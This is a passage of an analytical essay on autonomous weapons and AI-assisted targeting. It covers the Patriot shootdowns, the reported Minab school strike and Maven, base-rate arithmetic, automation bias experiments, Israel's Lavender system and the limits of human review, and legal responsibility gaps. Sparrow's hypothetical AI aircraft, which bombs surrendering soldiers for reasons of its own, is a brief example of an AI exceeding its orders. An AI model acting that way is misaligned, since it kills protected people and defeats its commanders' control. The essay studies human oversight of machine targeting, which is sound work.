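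John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for decades, describes how the second shootdown happened. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. On 2 April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile killed the F-18's pilot.

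Hawley attributes the false report to electromagnetic interference. Lewis writes that the Patriot system misclassified the F-18 itself as a missile heading for the area the system defended. An American radar aircraft had already reported the F-18 as friendly, but the Patriot had not matched that report with its own track. Lewis also blames the operator, who gave the order without examining the available information. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

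The Patriot case complicates both sides' arguments, because the machine made an error that a careful person might have corrected, but a person's order set off the shot. There is also no obvious human error rate to compare with the Patriot's, since people are too slow to intercept ballistic missiles without automation. A fair comparison would also have to count the people those missiles would have killed if not intercepted.

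### Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine has produced many claims about AI-guided weapons but few usable figures on their errors. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports one Ukrainian drone maker's claim that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets. Even if an independent test confirmed this figure, it would measure how often the system misses targets, not how often it wrongly attacks something else, such as a bus.

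Human Rights Watch (2026), in a statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, cited growing reports that autonomous weapons "are already being tested, integrated, and deployed". The statement does not include a count of attacks or errors.

More is known about Iran, although the best-documented case did not involve an autonomous weapon. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks, a missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported, citing two US officials, that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. By July, the Associated Press (2026) had reconstructed the attack from video, open sources and interviews, and reported that at least one American missile had struck the school. The Intercept reported at least 175 deaths, most of them children,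 while a UN-backed fact-finding mission later counted 157.

Most of what is known about what went wrong before the missile launch comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and other outlets have relayed their account. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, traces the problem back to a database that still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but satellite images had for years shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

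Intelligence officers are supposed to verify old entries against newer imagery, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. They had little time because the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the planning, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials also say that some staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence for planners, and expected it to flag outdated information.

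Three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the targeting platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if different people used different parts of the system. But the remedies would differ, because more warnings would not help people who already ignore them.

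How much AI contributed is still in dispute. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude, which works with Maven, helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of late October.

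None of this shows how well an autonomous weapon would recognise a school. The missiles were reportedly Tomahawks, which fly to a target that someone has already chosen, and they seem to have hit a site listed in the database as military. The UN-backed mission still found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because it considered the attack indiscriminate.

Machines might have prevented the attack if they had been used to check the database. A program that compared each entry with recent images could have detected the playground. A source told Bloomberg that after the attack, Palantir built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed.

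### From the operator to the designer

When a machine selects the target, the operator has fewer chances to make a mistake, but the people who built, trained and tested the machine have more. Their mistakes can originate long before the weapon is used, as the Patriot's automatic mode shows. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept very high risks. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a friendly aircraft is easier to confuse with a threat.

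Hawley calls the Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He had warned against the automatic mode in 1992, and regarded the shootdowns of 2003 as foreseeable accidents. An operator had little chance to correct a design decision that others had made decades earlier.

Training data can cause errors in a similar way. Technology and Society gives the example of an image-recognition program that had trouble with a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions. Vehicles on a battlefield often lie on their sides. Image recognition has improved since that example, which dates from 2019, but designers still have to guess which unusual sights a weapon will encounter, and the enemy has a strong incentive to create new ones.

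Testing is meant to reveal such faults before anyone uses the weapon, but it can only do so if the test conditions resemble those of the war. Technology and Society points out that engineers did not know how to predict when a vision program would misidentify something. Engineers may also test for the wrong thing. Lewis cites an early study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones but were never at fault. The cars obeyed the traffic rules but did not anticipate bad human drivers. A weapon could also follow every rule its designers gave it and still attack civilians whose behaviour they had not foreseen.

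Machine errors also repeat. One soldier may mistake a sickle for a rifle, but another from a farming family may recognise it. A thousand weapons with the same software will tend to make the same mistake on similar images until someone notices and corrects it, which can take a long time. The American commander in Afghanistan approved the Kunduz investigation seven weeks after the attack, and the Pentagon had still not published its findings on Minab nearly eight months after that attack.

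An army can, though, send one software correction to every weapon that runs the software. Training people is less reliable. After Kunduz, the military gave extra training to more than 9,000 people, and some of them will have forgotten it. If an army finds errors quickly and tests its corrections properly, its weapons might improve faster than soldiers do. If it rarely checks whom it has killed, the weapons would keep repeating the same mistake.

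### Why a low error rate can mislead

A machine with a lower error rate than soldiers can still carry out more wrongful attacks if it attacks more often. Suppose soldiers carry out 200 attacks and 5% of them, or 10, are wrongful. Suppose also that an autonomous weapon has an error rate of 2%, but finds targets so quickly that the army uses it for 2,000 attacks. Then 40 of its attacks are wrongful. At that error rate, the weapon would carry out more wrongful attacks than the soldiers if the army used it for more than 500 attacks.

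A supporter can fairly reply that the weapon also carried out 1,960 correct attacks, and that soldiers with a 5% error rate would have made about 103 wrongful attacks while carrying out the same number of correct ones. The machine is better if the army would have attacked all those targets anyway, but worse for civilians if the army attacks them only because the machine makes it easy. The opening of the Iran campaign makes the second possibility more than a theoretical concern, although we can't tell from the number of targets struck that day how many the software added.

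The second difficulty is that lawful targets may be rare among the objects a weapon examines. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. Its sensitivity is 95%, so it flags 95 of the 100. Its false alarm rate is 1%, so it also flags 99 of the other 9,900 objects. Of the 194 objects it flags, 99, or just over half, are not lawful targets.

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this detector as almost 99% accurate, because it classifies 9,896 of the 10,000 objects correctly. But most of those 9,896 are objects it rightly ignores, such as parked cars. If the weapon attacked everything it flagged, most of its attacks would be wrongful.

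When lawful targets are more common, a smaller share of the same detector's flags are wrong. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were lawful targets, it would flag 950 of them and 90 other objects, so about 9% of its flags would be wrong. This is one reason why success against warships or missiles is weak evidence of how well a weapon would perform in a city.

A second check could remove most of the false alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the first case, an independent sensor with the same error rates would leave about 1 of the 99 false alarms and about 90 of the lawful targets. The same software run on the same image would flag the same 99 objects. A person could provide the second check, unless automation bias leads that person to accept whatever the machine flags.

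### The missing comparison

To learn whether autonomous weapons make fewer targeting errors than people, an army would need to know how many attacks each carried out in similar conditions, and how many of those attacks were wrongful. Lewis's figure for Afghanistan is the share of civilian casualties that came from misidentification, so it doesn't show what share of attacks involved a misidentification. It also excludes the occasions when a soldier looked again and held fire.

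The figures for machines are no better as evidence. Livingstone reports an accuracy of roughly 60% for Maven, but Maven supports human planners and does not carry out attacks. Without the test conditions and human analysts' score on the same task, readers can't tell from this figure whether Maven or the analysts would make fewer errors. They also can't tell how many of the objects Maven flags would not be real targets, because that depends on how common real targets are.

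Famous disasters don't show how often people make targeting errors, because investigators examine attacks that went badly wrong, and hardly anyone writes a report on the thousands of cases in which a crew identified its target correctly. Disasters can show how errors happen, but any group of soldiers would look incompetent if people judged it by them alone. The Patriot would look just as bad if people counted only the two friendly aircraft it shot down and ignored the missiles it stopped.

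Even a complete list of attacks would be of little use if nobody established who was hit. The operators in Kabul believed they had struck a car full of explosives, and only further investigation showed that it was a civilian vehicle. Had the attack happened in a remote valley with no reporters, the military might have recorded it as a success. Much of what militaries find out also stays secret. The full inspector general's report on Kabul is classified. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes 66 pages of an earlier inquiry, but the New York Times had to sue to get them, and they were redacted.

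Lewis asked states in 2018 to compare the rates at which autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. He suggested that using autonomous weapons might count as a feasible precaution under the law if they did better. Technology and Society proposes a stricter test, under which manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove that a weapon outperforms people in similar circumstances before anyone used it. Both proposals need data that armies have either not collected or not released.

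## Does a human check catch the machine's errors?

A common compromise between a weapon that selects its own targets and a person who selects them all is to have the machine propose targets and a person decide whether to strike. The person may be "in the loop" and approve each strike, or "on the loop" and only able to veto it. In both cases, the army keeps most of the machine's speed, and the person is supposed to catch its mistakes.

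Even the United States, which objects to the word "control" as too restrictive, accepts that a human check can be worthless. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the US delegation to the Group of Governmental Experts, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement, if any. Researchers can at least partly determine how often this happens and how many errors a more careful operator would catch.

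### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as by approving a strike on a bus the software has marked as a troop carrier. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

People also make the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the Vincennes as an example, writing that the Aegis system correctly identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had no correct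 identification from it to reject, although they did ignore accurate altitude data.

People tend to stop watching a machine closely when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for the compromise, because a better machine leaves fewer errors to catch but may also make the person worse at catching them.

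Time pressure makes checking harder, because it takes longer to check a proposal than to agree with it. Software can also reduce the number of people who look at each target. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. A computer probably does much of that work better, but a smaller staff has fewer people who might notice signs of civilians, such as a playground.

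### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice in a simple military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. They then did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden.

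After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and randomized whether the recommendation was correct. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In some rounds they received no recommendation, for comparison.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They were more likely to switch for a human than for an AI when the adviser was said to be well tested, but more likely to switch for the AI when the adviser was said to be still in testing. People who did well in the practice rounds trusted themselves more. Those who got every practice round right switched on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

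People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer on the AI's advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

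Switching answers is only a rough measure of automation bias, though, because a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The participants were also members of the public.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

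Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may reduce automation bias, but they leave the cause open. They are right to be cautious, because the cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. Statistical adjustment can account for practice scores, but not for everything that leads a person to attend West Point.

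The results on algorithm aversion look much worse, though the cadet figure probably exaggerates how often people refuse a good correction. Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of all the rounds analysed, and the public in 45.1%. As the advice was correct in only about half the rounds, this would mean that cadets rejected good advice roughly nine times out of ten. But the analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number expected if it counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% of them with an AI adviser). That would include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer, so the cadet had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

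Real reviewers may well do worse than these participants at catching errors. The participants gave an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas an officer who approves targets from a machine's list sees the machine's answer first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. No army would knowingly use such an inaccurate targeting aid, so an officer would meet errors much less often. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, which matter a great deal when a person only supervises a weapon and must notice for themselves that something is wrong.

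The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. It is usually sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more, but in the experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was correct. If an army overstates how well it has tested a system, it may mainly mislead the operators who sensibly take testing into account.

### When the machine is better than its supervisor

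A much larger body of research compares the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Vaccaro and colleagues give these differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. In tasks where people chose among fixed options, much as a reviewer must approve or reject a target, the combination scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two.

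These averages combine opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

In one of the experiments, people working alone correctly told fake hotel reviews from real ones in 55% of cases. The AI alone got 73% right, and the two together got 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people got 81% right and the AI also got 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it do so in the wrong cases.

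This gives some support to Heller's view that people should be in the loop only where we cannot trust the weapon. If a machine selects targets better than its operator, the operator's corrections may lower its accuracy. But Heller expects people to remain better at selecting targets in dense cities for a long time, and the bird experiment is the more encouraging comparison for those settings.

The results do not transfer directly to weapons. The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online, and the effects varied widely between experiments. More importantly, overall accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Rejecting a lawful strike and approving an attack on a school each count as one error, but few people would consider them equally serious.

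If the machine's list of strikes stays the same, an approval step can only remove strikes from it, not add wrongful ones. This may save civilians even if it lowers overall accuracy by removing too many lawful strikes. The danger is that an army may accept a less accurate machine, or use it for many more attacks, because it counts on a person to catch the errors, and this could put more wrongful strikes on the list.

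### Twenty seconds per target

The Israeli system Lavender is the best-known case of officers reportedly approving a machine's proposals with very little checking. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the system at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

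Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. According to the officers, it recommended people as targets, and officers then authorised the strikes. +972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, stressed that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza.

According to Abraham, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence behind Lavender's choices. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. He approved dozens of targets a day this way and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", as quoted in *Lavender Unveiled* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. In a passage quoted by the news site Common Dreams, he recalled that officers at first checked whether the machine was getting confused, but at some point came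 to rely on it.

The officers were also in a hurry. One told the reporters that superiors were always pressing for more targets, according to the Israeli news site Ynetnews. The pressure to speed up approval predated the war. Abraham quotes a 2021 book in which the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200, writing under a pen name, complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

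The army seems to have known roughly how often Lavender was wrong. According to Ynetnews' account of the officers' testimony, an intelligence unit checked a random sample and put the system's accuracy at 90%, and the army then approved it for extensive use. At that rate, an officer who reviewed 30 targets a day would see about three people whom Lavender had marked by mistake. Checking that the target was a man would catch only the women among them, and a male teacher with no link to Hamas would always pass the check.

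If the one-in-ten error rate also held for all 37,000 people, Lavender marked about 3,700 by mistake. At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 would take one officer about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The Israeli army, the IDF, rejected much of this account. It told the Guardian, which had also reported the officers' claims, that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. UPI (2024) reported that the army's spokesman Nadav Shoshani also publicly defended the software a few days later.

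The two accounts differ more on what the army required than on what officers did. An army can require independent examination while its officers, short of time and under pressure, fail to carry it out, which would make their control nominal. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a 2024 Washington Post article, think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. The 20-second figure therefore rests on anonymous testimony.

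If the officers' account is right, automation bias explains only part of what happened. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator who trusts a machine too much from an organisation that tells operators, through its procedures, to trust the machine. Training might help an operator who is too trusting, but it would do little for an officer whose superiors had already accepted a 10% error rate and wanted more targets by the evening. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) warn in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that such an officer may even become the scapegoat for a system that left no real chance to intervene.

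### What a veto prevents and what it costs

In a hypothetical case, a machine proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are wrongful and 950 are lawful. A human reviewer stops 60% of the wrongful strikes and mistakenly stops 4% of the lawful ones. The review therefore prevents 30 wrongful strikes and 38 lawful ones, while 20 wrongful strikes still go ahead.

If engineers improve the machine until only 10 of its 1,000 proposals are wrong, the same reviewer prevents 6 wrongful strikes but blocks about 40 lawful ones. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct proposals to reject by mistake.

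The cost of preventing one wrongful strike follows from three numbers. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops, and *f* the share of right proposals that the reviewer stops. Then

lawful strikes lost per wrongful strike prevented = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*s* × *p*)

With 50 wrong proposals in 1,000, the answer is about 1.3. With 10, it is 6.6.

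Whether 6.6 is too many depends on the consequences of a lost strike. If the target is an ammunition depot, a mistaken veto may delay the attack by a day while the reviewer asks for a newer photograph. If the target is a missile on its way to a ship, a mistaken veto may kill the crew. The same reviewer could therefore be well worth having for planned strikes on buildings but dangerous in missile defence.

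Now suppose that automation bias cuts the share of wrong proposals the reviewer stops from 60% to 10%, while everything else stays the same.

| Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Share of wrong ones stopped | Wrongful strikes prevented | Wrongful strikes that go ahead | Lawful strikes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 | 38 |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 | 38 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 | about 40 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 | about 40 |

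When the machine makes 50 wrong proposals, the biased reviewer prevents only 5 wrongful strikes and cancels 38 lawful ones. Cancelling 4% of all strikes at random would prevent 2 wrongful strikes and cancel the same number of lawful ones, so the reviewer's judgement prevents only 3 more wrongful strikes per 1,000 proposed. With the better machine, the biased reviewer cancels about 40 lawful strikes for each wrongful one prevented.

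Keeping the 4% fixed is a little unfair, because a person who accepts nearly everything will probably reject fewer correct proposals too. If the share of correct proposals rejected fell to 0.5%, the army would lose only about 5 lawful strikes. Commanders would then have little reason to notice that the review was achieving almost nothing.

A review that has stopped working can do harm if the army still relies on it. For example, commanders might have to choose between a careful machine that makes 50 wrong proposals in 1,000 and has no reviewer, and a faster one that makes 100 and has a reviewer. They would choose the faster machine if they expected the reviewer to stop 60% of its wrong proposals, leaving 40 wrongful strikes. But if automation bias had reduced that 60% to 10%, 90 wrongful strikes would go ahead, compared with 50 from the careful machine. The faster machine's error rate is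 the one that the officers reported for Lavender.

### Why the reviewer needs other information

A veto lets a person stop a strike but doesn't help them know which strike to stop. A reviewer who sees only the machine's verdict can do no better than guess. If such a reviewer rejects 10% of the 1,000 proposals at random, they will block about 5 of the 50 wrongful strikes, along with 95 lawful ones.

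Even a conscientious reviewer with no automation bias can miss most of the errors. Suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong proposals come from an out-of-date database and the other 10 from images that the software has misread. A reviewer who studies the images but cannot check the database might catch 6 of the 10 image errors and none of the 40 database errors, because those will not look wrong. The reviewer has then stopped 12% of the errors, hardly more than the biased reviewer's 10%.

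The strike on the school in Minab was reportedly an error of this kind. Anyone who checked the proposed strike against the main targeting database would have found the site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and could have approved the strike even after an hour's careful thought. Recent satellite images would have been more useful than more time to think.

A second reviewer helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each stop 60% of the 50 wrong proposals, and their mistakes are independent, only 8 wrongful strikes go ahead instead of the 20 that would get past one reviewer. They also block about 74 lawful strikes instead of 38. If both reviewers look at the same screen, close to 20 wrongful strikes may still go ahead. An army might therefore do better to give one officer a second source of information than to add another officer who sees the same source.

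Designers often show reviewers the machine's reasons or confidence level to help them, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. An explanation drawn from a bad database will be as misleading as the recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which concluded that the most effective designs get people to verify the machine's output independently, and that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

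Other information takes time and people to collect, and it may also be wrong. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, so an analyst who checked one tool against another could easily have confirmed an error. Someone also has to pass the information on, which the officer on the USS Sides failed to do.

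In the dispute over Lavender, the information analysts consulted before approving a name therefore matters more than whether the army calls Lavender a system or a database. They could have caught many of the mistakes if they compared each name with separate intelligence, as the IDF says its directives require, but very few if they only spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man.

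## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target?

If a soldier shoots a farmer after mistaking a shovel for a rifle, an investigator knows whose decision to examine first. When a weapon selects the farmer by itself, a programmer, a tester, a commander and an operator have all contributed to the attack, but perhaps none of them chose the farmer as a target or could have known that the weapon would. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a wrongful harm occurs and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. They disagree about whether autonomous weapons would create such gaps and how much the gaps would matter.

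### Control and knowledge

The term "responsibility gap" goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and controls both what she does and what follows from it.

For ordinary machines, a simple rule satisfies both conditions. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual in effect transfers control to the operator, because she can learn from it what the machine will do.

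Matthias argues that this rule fails for machines that keep learning while they operate. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and the code correct, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing. Neither could have predicted the accident. The accident need not be a sign of bad workmanship, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

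Matthias accepts that accidents without a culprit are nothing new. If a technician steers a Mars vehicle by remote control, with a sandstorm blocking the view and signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody blames the technician when the vehicle falls into a hole. Society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common.

His argument applies most directly to a weapon that changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. The Harpy instead follows priorities that people stored before launch. Image-recognition software that engineers trained in a laboratory and then froze is an intermediate case. It no longer learns, but if it is a neural network, engineers can only test how it behaves and cannot directly inspect what it has learned.

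### Programmer, commander, machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no pilot.

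The programmer is responsible if they wrote the program negligently. But if the manufacturer warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on that risk. The more the weapon learns for itself, the less its behaviour reflects the original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmer for what such a weapon does to blaming parents for what their grown children do.

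One reason to hold the commander responsible is that the commander knew the risk and sent the weapon anyway. Sparrow thinks this reason is good enough if the weapon is merely unpredictable, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for a shell that lands off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and Sparrow thinks it would then be unfair to hold the commander responsible.

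Sparrow argues that people can hold the machine itself responsible only if they can punish it, and that punishment requires that it can suffer in a way people would take seriously. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so there would be no point in sending it to war to spare soldiers.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the people it kills. He says that if nobody is responsible, we treat our enemies like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accidental death in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

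The aircraft in Sparrow's example bombs its victims knowingly and for reasons of its own, so the example is not a targeting error. No other weapon described so far in this debate has reasons of its own. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons "remain analogous to other long-range weapons that may go awry". His argument therefore gives no reason to think that a Harpy creates a responsibility gap.

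Sparrow compares the future machines he has in mind to child soldiers, who can make choices but cannot fully answer for them. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, 2016) uses the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around northern Uganda, and nobody doubts that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. An adult who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is responsible in the same way if the learner crashes. This reply is convincing when commanders know that a weapon is not competent to do its job, but less so when careful tests have given them good reason to trust it.

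### What the law can reach

States in the CCW have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). This rules out the machine as one of Sparrow's three candidates for responsibility but leaves open the choice between the other two.

Responsibility is hardest to establish under criminal law, because most serious crimes require a particular state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Its war crimes include intentionally directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A commander who sincerely believes that a weapon will attack only tanks has committed neither crime if it hits a bus. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls this a mens rea gap, after the legal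 term for a guilty mind, because the system that carries out the attack cannot form criminal intent. There is no gap if the commander uses the weapon to hit the bus deliberately.

Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, lies between these cases. Many lawyers think that under the Rome Statute, recklessness is not enough for guilt in most crimes. But when the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, the commander of Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, in 2003, it held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful. Whether a commander is guilty for recklessly using a poorly tested weapon might therefore depend on which court hears the case.

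Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be liable for crimes they did not order. The Rome Statute applies it to military commanders who knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But the doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one.

It is also hard to establish what the commander should have known. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, the leading legal authority goes against the tempting argument that anyone who has read a weapon's test results should have known it would sometimes attack the wrong target. The paper explains that a system acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning before the harm occurs. A commander can also deny knowing what the weapon would do because time passes between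 authorising it and the attack. That denial would be hard to sustain for a second wrongful attack if the commander had kept using the weapon after the first.

A state is responsible for violations of IHL by its armed forces, even if no one had a guilty mind, and it may have to pay compensation. It makes little difference whether a soldier or a machine selected the target, because the state's soldiers launched the weapon. But someone still has to show a violation, and the law does not forbid every attack that kills civilians. If the commander took all feasible precautions and reasonably expected the weapon to hit a military radar, the state can argue that it broke no rule. Victims also rarely have a court where they can sue a foreign army. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died on Flight 655, but never admitted legal liability.

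The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed another route, "war torts". In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation without proving a crime. Crootof would make the state, rather than an individual, liable for serious violations of IHL that its autonomous weapons cause. Victims could receive compensation even if no officer had the criminal intent needed for a conviction, and states would have a financial reason to choose and test weapons carefully. However, a rich state might treat the payments as one more cost of war, and relatives who want to see someone punished would get money instead.

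### A mistake, a gamble and a malfunction

Three cases show how differently these rules work out.

A soldier may mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle and attack him. If the soldier looked carefully but the light was poor, he has committed no crime, because he did not intend to attack a civilian. He should explain what he saw and will probably always regret the attack, but it would be harsh to blame him. If he could easily have looked again and did not, he deserves blame for his carelessness, even if no court convicts him of a war crime.

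In the second case, a commander sends a radar-hunting munition to circle for nine hours over a town with a civilian airport. He knows the seeker cannot tell the airport's radar from a military one. The munition destroys the airport's radar and kills two technicians. The commander did not choose that radar, but he knew what kind of mistake the weapon was likely to make and could have prevented it with a smaller search area. He is to blame, along with any superior who knew the plan and approved it. The state is also responsible, because its forces clearly did not take feasible precautions. Whether the commander is guilty of a war crime depends on whether the court accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt.

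In the third case, another commander sends the same kind of munition over an empty desert for half an hour. The manufacturer has tested it thoroughly and the crew has followed every instruction. A fault that no reasonable test would have revealed makes the munition leave its search area and hit a clinic. Nobody was negligent, so nobody is guilty or blameworthy. The state may choose to pay compensation, and a strict liability rule could force it to. This is a real gap in blame, but it doesn't depend on how sophisticated the munition is.

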